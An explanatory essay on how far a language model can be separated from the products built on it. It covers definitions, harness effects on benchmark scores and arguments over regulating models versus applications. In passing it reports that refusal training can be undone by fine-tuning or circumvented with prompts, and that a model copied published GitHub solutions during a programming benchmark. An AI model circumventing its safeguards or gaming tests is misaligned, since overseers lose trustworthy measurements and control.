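# Can a language model's capabilities be separated from the product built on it? Commoditisation, risk and responsibility

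## Models, systems and products

A language model is a computer program that programmers train rather than write rule by rule, adjusting billions of numbers until it continues pieces of text plausibly. Most people use language models only through products such as a chat app, a coding tool or the help window on an airline's website. To build such a product, a company connects one or more models to instructions, databases, filters and a user interface, then sells the result for a stated purpose. The model can usually do much more than that purpose requires. For example, the model that answers an airline customer's questions about a lost suitcase can also write software and summarise a chemistry paper.

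How far a model can be separated from the product built on it is a practical question as well as a conceptual one. A company that trains models may hold that misuse is the responsibility of whoever builds and sells the products, and the product builder may reply that the capability being misused came with the model. Legislators who want to place duties on either of them need to know where the model ends and the product begins, and the European Union's AI Act already gives separate duties to the makers of each. Everyday usage is a poor guide to this boundary because engineers, companies and lawyers use "model" to mean several different things.

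### From trained numbers to a help window

Fin, a customer-service assistant from the software company Intercom, is a convenient example because Intercom has described how it is built and has changed the model it uses more than once.

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the developer's work into stages. The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of data. It then pre-trains the model by running billions or trillions of examples through it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. The result is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input.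 *What policy makers need to know about AI*, by the machine-learning researcher Howard (2024), prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The code that runs the weights is fewer than 300 lines long, and Howard points out that the weights do nothing while they are only stored on a disk.

An integrator turns a model into a system that can take a question and return an answer. Intercom built the early versions of Fin on models trained by other companies. The first version ran on OpenAI's technology, and Fortune (2024) reported that Fin 2 ran on Claude, from the rival laboratory Anthropic. Intercom built the rest of the system. When a customer sends a message, Intercom's software checks whether it meets a preset condition, such as being a complaint, that should trigger another procedure, and whether the client company has written a fixed answer.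 According to Fin's site, the software then searches the client's knowledge sources, scores what it finds, ranks outdated material lower and passes the best pieces to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes an answer, and a further step checks it against standards of accuracy and safety.

A system consists of one or more models and the interface, instructions, tools, filters and settings that connect them to users or other software. Fin contains several models, and a diagram that OpenAI published shows six stages, each running on specialised language models. ChatGPT is also a system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from GPT-5, a model inside it. Journalists often don't distinguish models from systems. Fortune, for example, described the first Fin as running on ChatGPT.

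A system becomes a product when somebody offers it to users for a stated purpose and under terms of use, whether free or paid. A system that its builder shows to nobody is not a product. Intercom designs and markets Fin for customer service, which is therefore Fin's intended purpose. The deployer is the company, such as a retailer or airline, that puts Fin on its website, supplies the help articles and sets the tone. The user is the customer who asks Fin for help, for example with a lost suitcase.

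Other writers divide the chain differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for anyone who adapts a model to a particular use, including integrators, and allows for several deployers in a row. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic distinguishes "operators", who build on its service, from end users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds intermediaries, such as firms that fine-tune or monitor models for others. These labels matter less than how unevenly knowledge is spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that users understand best what they will do with the assistant, and so how a failure would harm them. But they may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

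One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that a firm may be upstream of one organisation and downstream of another. Anthropic was both upstream and downstream of Intercom, because it trained a model on which Intercom built Fin and then deployed Fin for its own customer support. Intercom has since become a developer as well. Fin now runs on purpose-built models trained on customer-service conversations, one of which, Fin Apex 1.0, writes the final answers.

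### Where the model ends

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, examined whether researchers, regulators and standards bodies agree on what "AI model" and "AI system" mean. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They concluded that both terms lack clear, consistent definitions. They found fewer definitions of "AI model" and related terms (43) than of "AI system" and related terms (83). The academic search covered only English texts, so these counts are weak evidence of usage elsewhere.

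Much of the confusion comes from a change in the meaning of "model". In older AI research, a model was a representation of the world that a program consulted, for instance to work out that food in a closed fridge is going off. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many regulators borrow, adopted that meaning in 2019. By 2024, as Sun and colleagues show, a single OECD memorandum described a model as a representation, as a core component of a system and as any function from inputs to outputs. The OECD had deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system, but legislators have since based legal duties on wording derived from that definition.

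Sun and colleagues propose narrow definitions for today's neural networks. The model is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that ties these and any other components together. By these definitions, a model alone is never a system, because it has no contact with anything outside itself. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. This test gives the following results for an assistant like Fin.

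| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Unsettled | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if built in | No | No |
| Filter made of fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| Filter trained on examples | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that an integrator places ahead of every conversation, such as "keep it short" or "never promise a refund". It contains no parameters, so it falls outside the model. Whether it is part of the system is less clear. Sun and colleagues say in their text that a stored system prompt can be a core component, but in their tables they class it as only an input. Their definition of a system includes the configuration, which supports counting the prompt as a component.

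The help articles are data, and they also stay outside the model. Sun and colleagues do assign text that the developer used in training to the model, because it shaped the parameters. They count the database as a component when the integrator has built it in, but they also list its status among the questions they leave open. They hold that a retrieval component only fetches data and so is not a model. Fin is harder to classify, because if specialised language models carry out the search and the ranking, as OpenAI's diagram indicates, then the retrieval machinery has trained parameters of its own.

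Filters are the hardest case for the test. One that blocks a list of forbidden words has no parameters and belongs to the system. But many filters are neural networks trained to recognise dangerous requests, and Sun and colleagues classify these in two ways. In their table, they count filters as part of the model "in some cases", but in their discussion of European law they treat output filters and guardrails as system-level components. Another of their rules could resolve this. They propose that several trained parts make up a single model when the parts work together on one inference and cannot perform it separately. A filter that scores a message for danger does so alone, so it is more natural to call it a second model in the same system.

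*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) instead generally counts programmed guardrails as part of the model unless the model's creator obtained them from a separate entity. Under this rule, the same word list would be part of the model if the developer wrote it but not if a contractor supplied it. This may suit an auditor tracing suppliers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the model consists of.

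An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained and attached to a model while the model's original weights stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common method. An adapter meets both conditions, but if an integrator trains one on airline complaints and attaches it to a bought-in model, the result has two makers, and the test does not determine whether it is a new model or the old one altered. The amount of extra training is a poor guide to this. Howard describes a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that other developers fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time, after which it gave entirely different answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang.

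### Handing over the weights, or running them

A developer can let others benefit from a finished model by releasing it or by deploying it. Howard uses "release" to mean making the weights and code available to somebody else, free or for money. Deployment means creating and running a system that uses them, such as a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. One deployment can be built on another. For example, the developer deploys a model behind an API, and an integrator deploys a product on top of the API without ever holding the weights.

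After launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to both and later restored it. It could not have done this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. People can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring.

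Usage is inconsistent here as well. The first edition of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that release and deployment are easy to confuse, and reserved "model release" for making trained models available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. The 2026 edition explicitly includes access through an API alone, which Howard would count as deployment. His distinction is more useful for questions of control because it depends on who has the weights. He uses it to argue that the law should regulate deployment but not release, though one can accept the definition without accepting that policy.

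Releasing a model does not make it usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a component from access to it, meaning the practical ability to use it. An airline's support manager who downloads a large open-weight model still needs the computing infrastructure to run it and enough technical skill to get useful results.

### One name for the whole bundle

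Companies seldom sell a model's parameters alone. They often package the model with filters, content moderation and a system prompt, and call the whole package "the model". Sun and colleagues trace this usage in the documents that developers publish at launch. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the term "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document covers product-level safety filtering.

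Products with different names can run on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one language model, with identical weights, so on the narrow definition they are two systems but a single model. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers.

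The earlier Fable 5 had the opposite mismatch, with one name covering several models. Anthropic ran it alongside classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems. When they flagged a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the reply instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and promised to tell users whenever it did. Still, a customer who reports what "Fable 5" can or cannot do in biology may be describing Opus.

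Sun and colleagues think that when a bundled package clearly contains a model, its seller still has a model provider's obligations. They support a proposal that providers state in their documentation exactly where they think the model ends.

### Three meanings of "separable"

People who claim that a model can or cannot be separated from a product may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

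The claim that a model can be separated from a product may mean that an observer can tell the model apart from the product's other parts. This is mostly true of Fin. Intercom replaced OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, and later with its own, while it continued to sell Fin, and OpenAI describes the architecture as "model-agnostic". Trained filters and adapters make the model's boundary less clear but do not remove it.

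Separating a model's capabilities from the product may mean attributing an ability to one part and not to the rest. Suppose Fin correctly tells a passenger that the airline owes her compensation. The language model wrote the sentence, a help article supplied the rule, and the ranking step placed this year's article above last year's. Even a complete list of the parts doesn't show which one deserves the credit. Sun and colleagues decline to define a model by the tasks it performs largely because such abilities may arise from the interaction between the model and everything around it. Blame is also hard to assign. The developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app, argued unsuccessfully in court that its sexual content came from the model they had integrated.

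Or they may mean that someone can control one part without controlling the other. An integrator can use prompts and filters to restrict an assistant to customer service without changing the model's weights, though how well those restrictions hold is a separate question. Control over the system can also leave the model unchanged. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and gave users new rights. As Sun and colleagues note, the company did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

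## What a capability is and whether it belongs to the model

A capability is what someone can make a model do reliably with a stated harness and budget. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it context, gives it tools and runs it over many steps. The budget is the limit on the money, time or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) that a run may use. The definition includes both because a model's performance varies so much with them. A model may solve a problem when the user asks it to work step by step, fail when the user wants the answer at once, and decline when the problem concerns explosives. These different results are poor evidence that the model gained or lost an ability between requests.

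### What "can" means

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), like Sun and colleagues, take a model to be only its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the tools and even the procedure that turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into text.

The simplest account, which they think most engineers hold, is that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of background conditions. A program that outputs random tokens fails this test because it prints a correct answer only occasionally. A good model with a bad prompt passes, because a better prompt exists. But the account also counts coincidences as capabilities. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model will reliably print the right sum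 without adding anything. A model that memorised a benchmark's answers during training would also give the right answers without working them out.

Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions and across a range of suitable tasks, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. They call producing such an output "trying", for short, but their account doesn't depend on whether models really try. Their test is behavioural. An output directed at addition should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The user who demanded 57 would still get 57 after changing 23 to 24, so that output wasn't an attempt at addition. An evaluator discards such outputs and measures success on the rest.

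The test's inventors admit that it has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is little to hold constant. Behaviour can also fit more than one explanation, in which case an evaluator may have to look at the model's internal computations.

### A model that needs tools and a model that refuses

Suppose a model gets long multiplications wrong on its own but always gets them right with a calculator. On the conditional account it can multiply, because the calculator is just another background condition. It also passes the behavioural test, since it sends the calculator a different request when the numbers change. This seems generous, and a harness could provide even more help, such as a finished program for the whole task that the model only has to start. The condition on trying excludes the crudest cases, such as a prompt that contains the answer, but it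 doesn't set a limit on how much help is allowed. It is more informative to specify the help and say that the model can multiply with a calculator but not without one.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a different way to handle elaborate harnesses: treat the model and its harness together as a new model. That is a mistake under Sun and colleagues' narrow definition, because ordinary code contains no trained parameters. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. The narrow convention is better for questions of responsibility, because the harness and the model often have different makers.

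The conditional account handles refusals better. Developers commonly use human ratings of a model's outputs to train it to decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves intact its success when it does try. They point out that the training alters the parameters relatively little, that a little further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. By contrast, asking a model to reason step by step raises how often it succeeds when it tries.

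Similarly, if a content filter outside the model caught every harmful output, the system would be unable to deliver such outputs, but the model would still be able to produce them. Harding and Sharadin call this "masking", a term they borrow from philosophers along with the comparison to a vase packed in bubble wrap. Nobody can break the vase while it is wrapped, but people still have the general ability to break vases.

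The account gets one kind of refusal wrong. Imagine training so effective that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so the account would credit it with an ability that nobody could ever bring out. Harding and Sharadin accept that this looks like the wrong answer, and they propose an amendment requiring that there be some action the model has a real probability of performing, by which it would end up doing X. Under this amendment, the perfectly refusing model lacks the capability. In 2024, they described the case as hypothetical.

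### Success as a function

A model's success on a given set of tasks, s(m, h, b), depends on the model m, the harness h and the budget b. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures that run in a loop. The first builds the model's context. The second carries out the action the model outputs, such as a search, and records the result. The third decides when to stop. In an airline's assistant, these procedures would select the help articles, look up the booking and hand the customer over to a person when the conversation stalls.

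A benchmark score is the value of s at a single point. People who quote it as a fact about the model assume it would be about the same with another harness and another budget.

Inferring a capability from a score also requires a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of a correct answer, under a fixed computing budget, reaches a chosen level of reliability. A single success or failure is weak evidence of capability or its absence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model can fail one item because the question was ambiguous or the grading software misread the answer. The right threshold depends on what is at stake. An airline needs its assistant to be right nearly always, whereas for some harmful outputs a single success may be cause for concern.

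For risk, the relevant quantity is the highest success that a particular actor could reach:

C(m, A) = max s(m, h, b), over every harness h that actor A could build or obtain and every budget b available to A.

This is the "at least one set of background conditions" of the philosophers' account, restricted to conditions that a particular person can bring about. An airline passenger can vary only the messages she types. A programmer with access to the model through an API can write a new harness. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also train them further, so the maximum has to include altered versions of m. Strictly, further training produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin note that if very little of it is enough to bring out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

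Nobody can try every harness, so a measurement usually gives a lower bound on this maximum. But a measurement can also be too high. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a widely used test of programming ability, found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. Only 237 of those results held up when GitHub was blocked. An evaluator who tries many harnesses and reports the best run will also tend to overestimate the maximum, because the best run is often partly lucky.

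### GPT-6 Astra and two ways of remembering

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that people can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so it is not just the share of games solved.

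On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
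| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harnesses differ in what they let the model retain. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse its earlier work.

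OpenAI had already explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from only a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When they kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

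The two headline scores for Astra come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the Provider Adapter's lead over the Standard harness ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Extra effort raised the score considerably under the Standard harness, apart from an unexplained dip at the low setting, but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, and it was about 3.7 times faster on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses.

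OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions. OpenAI had argued in July that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and had recommended tests that use the same settings as its own products. At Astra's launch, it reported 99.9% and declared the benchmark saturated. ARC Prize held that the Standard harness measures how models compare under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. ARC Prize will publish results from both, clearly labelled. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it did not claim that Astra was such a system.

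OpenAI's recommendation is sensible for buyers of its products, since they will use the model with those features on. ARC Prize's position is better for comparing laboratories. The 99.9% figure matters more for risk, because it is closer to what a capable user could get from the model.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology site TNW, went further than either. It rightly objected to comparing Astra's 99.9% under the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness, a widely repeated comparison that had also appeared in TNW's own coverage. But its headline overstates the case, because Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%. That experiment used the public games, so the comparison with Astra is loose, but the gap is far too wide to suggest that the harness alone produced Astra's score.

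By contrast, Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The 99.95% figure is a vendor's result for its own product and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the leaderboard score was far below what users could already get from Opus 5.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although the model wrote the tools itself and the harness only provided a place to run them.

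### Dividing the credit

Dividing credit for a success between the model and the harness requires at least two models, each run under the same two harnesses on the same tasks. ARC Prize's figures for Astra don't include such a comparison, but the *MedicalHarness* experiment does. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The table shows the share of 24 browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial, that two of the models completed under OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, and Anthropic's, Claude Code.

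| Model | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Suppose a hospital switches from GPT-OSS under Codex to Qwen under Claude Code, and the success rate rises from 0.00 to 0.47. If it changes the model first, the new model adds 0.42 and the new harness adds 0.05. If it changes the harness first, the new harness adds 0.26 and the new model adds 0.21.

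| Order of change | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Harness first | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The hospital ends up with the same system either way, but the model gets 89% of the credit in one order and 45% in the other. The two orders would agree only if the better harness added the same amount to both models, but it adds 0.26 to one and 0.05 to the other. Nothing about the finished system determines how much of that 0.21 difference to credit to the model.

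The average over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives the model about 67% of the credit. But the answer depends on where the comparison starts. The same calculation gives the model about 73% if it starts from OpenClaw, an open-source harness, instead of Codex. Averaging is a reasonable way to split a bill and may suit a contract, but it doesn't show how much of the ability was in the model.

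These two models are an extreme case. Under Codex, GPT-OSS passed none of the intermediate checks and used about 0.1 million tokens per task, compared with 4.1 million under Claude Code, which suggests that it barely started the tasks. The best harness clearly beat the runner-up in only two of the study's 20 combinations of model and task type, one of which was GPT-OSS on browser tasks.

### What better harnesses have added

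In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare the gains from tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better fine-tuning data on a common scale. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as a plain model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

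Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used under 1% as much computing power as the original training, though some techniques needed 100 times as much computing power to produce each answer.

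Davidson and colleagues took these estimates from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training would. The techniques they covered also change different arguments of s. A new prompt changes the harness, fine-tuning changes the model, and sampling 100 answers uses a larger budget. They proposed that developers leave a safety buffer by putting protections in place before a model reaches a dangerous level, because many people could afford to improve it after release.

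More recent work holds the model fixed and changes only the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several such results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. On another leaderboard, one model's scores differed by up to nearly 48 points between harnesses. Developers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances in their models, so harness effects of this size could easily reverse a ranking.

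Some of the variation is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's average score on simulated retail customer service by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each combination ran only once on 15 tasks, and the paper estimates single-trial noise at 0.133.

The best evidence against large harness effects comes from Dan and colleagues, who ran three open-weight models under three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. For two of the models, the best and worst harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in results. In *MedicalHarness*, it explained 12% of the variance, the interaction between model and harness another 12%, the model 58%, and variation between repeated runs 18%.

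These percentages are closer than they look, because the two studies analysed different things. Dan and colleagues analysed individual passes and failures. Most of the variation came from the task or from chance, and the model explained only 2.7%. Wang and colleagues analysed averages over many tasks, which removes the differences between tasks. The harness effect was about a ninth of the model effect in the programming study and a fifth in the medical one. The two steady models already solved at least 95% of the programming tasks, which left little for a harness to improve. Inkling, the third and weakest model, varied by 7.5 points.

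The programming study also found large differences in token use between harnesses. The model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 1.3 million under another. For an actor with a fixed budget, a harness that halves token use can matter as much as one that raises the score.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings from different harnesses agree, and found values from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The paper recommends testing each model under several harnesses to learn about the model, and treating the harness as part of what is measured when choosing a system.

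### In what sense a capability is separable

An observer can distinguish the model's part in a performance from the harness's, in the sense that they can identify each and vary one while the other stays fixed. *MedicalHarness* did this for 25 pairs.

A capability can only partly be attributed to the model. The claim that a model can resolve insurance denials with some harness that a hospital could afford is about the model, and experiments can support or refute it without dividing credit between the model and the harness. The claim that the model is responsible for 67% of the success depends on the method used to divide that credit.

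Whether an ability belongs to the model also depends on what the harness contributes. Often the harness mainly removes an obstacle. On the medical calculation and record-search tasks, Wang and colleagues found that harnesses differed by up to 0.54 in how often they delivered an answer, but on questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. When the researchers stopped their own test harness from summarising old material, Qwen ran out of room in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell by 0.39. In such cases it is natural to say that the model had the ability and the harness let the model use it. An airline's booking database, by contrast, supplies facts that no model could produce alone, so the credit for those facts belongs to the database.

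Control is separable too, but limited. An integrator who changes only the harness changes s at one point, but the maximum of s does not change for anyone who can reach the same model through a different harness.

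## The argument that a general model is a tool like any other

Some people argue that the law should leave general models alone because they can do so many different things. They compare a model to an electric motor, which can go into almost any machine, and point out that nobody expects the motor's manufacturer to answer for what every machine does. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

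1. A general-purpose model has no purpose of its own.
2. Harm arises when somebody puts the model to a particular use.
3. The developer can neither foresee nor control those uses.
4. Responsibility should follow foresight and control.
5. So the law should govern applications and users, not models.

The premises about purpose, harm and control are factual, but the one about responsibility is a moral principle, which someone could reject while accepting the others. Proponents disagree about what the conclusion requires. Some would exempt only the release of a model's weights, while others would exempt everything short of a finished application.

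### Motors, printing presses and personal computers

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares AI to an electric motor in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He calls Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor a technology and the blender or electric car that contains it an application. In the same way, he treats software that has learned from data as a technology until engineers build it into something with a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Ng argues that regulators can work out what they want from a blender or a diagnostic tool, and what they want to prevent, but that a motor has too many uses for them to do this.

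Ng was objecting to a White House executive order that judged a model's risk by the amount of computation used to train it, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. He grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Similarly, people can get bad medical advice or disinformation from a small model or a large one. He would instead grade applications by what is at stake and how many people they reach, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100 users.

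The comparison shows that horsepower is an incomplete measure of risk, but not that it is useless. A small model and a large one can both write a misleading post, but the small one may fail at something harder, such as planning a long cyberattack, whatever harness its user builds. Training computation is a crude way to identify the models that would succeed. Ng's examples hardly test it, because a weak model can cause most of the harms he lists.

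Ng later used the example of the motor to argue against legal liability. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in his newsletter, he imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable for any harmful use. Manufacturers would either close down or make motors too small to be useful, which would put an end to dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. He added in TIME that a computer manufacturer can't guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack into a bank.

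The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, developed the computer comparison with a real case. In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, yet it would have been absurd to prosecute Microsoft. By the same reasoning, if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is at fault, not Meta. The think tank also notes that the same vision capability that lets a model describe a room to a blind person could let a drone find its target. But it accepts that some coming capabilities will be dangerous, and that limits on what developers may release could sometimes be right. This is a large concession, because if generality excused the maker of a model, it would also excuse the maker of a dangerous one.

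Howard reaches a similar position by arguing that a model only turns one list of numbers into another, which harms nobody until someone connects the model to something else. He therefore puts models in the same class as pen and paper, the printing press and encryption. Governments and churches tried to control several of these at the source. In 1501, for example, Pope Alexander VI required printers to get permission before publishing books. The United States instead passed narrower laws, such as those against libel.

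Howard's main practical worry is about open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can change a model's behaviour with a few hours of fine-tuning, so no developer can honestly show before release that a model can't cause harm. If a law required this, strong models would be available only from companies that sell access to them. Outside researchers would also be unable to study the weights, which he regards as necessary for designing safe systems.

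Howard and Ng would draw the legal line in different places. Howard would regulate every deployment, including APIs and systems a laboratory runs only internally. An API seems to count as technology under Ng's definition, because nobody has yet built it into anything with a particular purpose. A law that followed Howard would still place heavy duties on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

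### The email and the attachment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their version of the argument on what information is available to a model. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly about misuse that doesn't involve tricking the model. Suppose a criminal asks for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open the attachment. The email is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. Only refusing to write any emails would guarantee that the model never wrote a phishing email.

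Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions an aspiring bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's outputs. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

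*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this argument part of a larger view of AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It describes a phishing attack as a series of tasks, such as collecting personal details from social media, choosing targets and writing the messages. It says that none of the tasks is malicious in itself and only the attacker's own code shows how they fit together. This is convincing for writing the messages but less so for the last task it lists, exploiting compromised accounts with stolen credentials.

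One could try to give the model the missing context, for instance by letting it read a user's search history to judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would make the system less secure, because a program should have access only to what it needs, and a model holding personal data is a target for theft.

The essay's title led some readers to think its authors expected little from AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explained that they had compared AI to electricity and expected it to have profound effects. Their central claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene and leaves plenty of room for regulation. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms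 such as deepfakes.

### Force and skill

A motor supplies force and leaves the skill to whoever builds or runs the machine, whereas a language model also supplies some of the skill. Ng makes this point in his Senate statement, where he looks forward to a time when anyone can "hire intelligence at a low cost". Hiring an expert provides a different kind of help from buying a motor.

| | Who supplies the skill? | Who chooses the steps? | Can the maker intervene after sale? |
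|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Whoever designs and runs the machine | Whoever designs and runs the machine | No |
| Knife | The user | The user | No |
| Personal computer | The user and the software's authors | The user and the software's authors | Slightly, through updates |
| Hired expert | The expert | Mostly the expert | There is no maker, but the expert can refuse or stop |
| Language model | The model, to a large extent | The user in a chat, often the model in an agent | Yes if the developer hosts it, no once others have the weights |

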